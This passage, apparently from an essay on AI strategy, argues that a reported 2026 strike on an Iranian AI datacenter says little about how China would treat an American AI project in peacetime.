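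He may be right, but he does not speak for the United States and Israel, which say they aimed their campaign at capabilities connected with the war. Other strikes hit a medical research institute, an optics laboratory and a satellite laboratory, which suggests that AI was at most one target in a wider attack on Iranian science and technology. News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) cites an Iranian agency as saying that the datacenter also supported thousands of other digital services.

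A center that trained Persian models for local companies was also far from an intelligence recursion. Even if the attackers meant to keep Iran from developing AI, the strike is poor evidence of how China would treat an American project in peacetime, because Iran was much weaker than the attackers and already fighting them.
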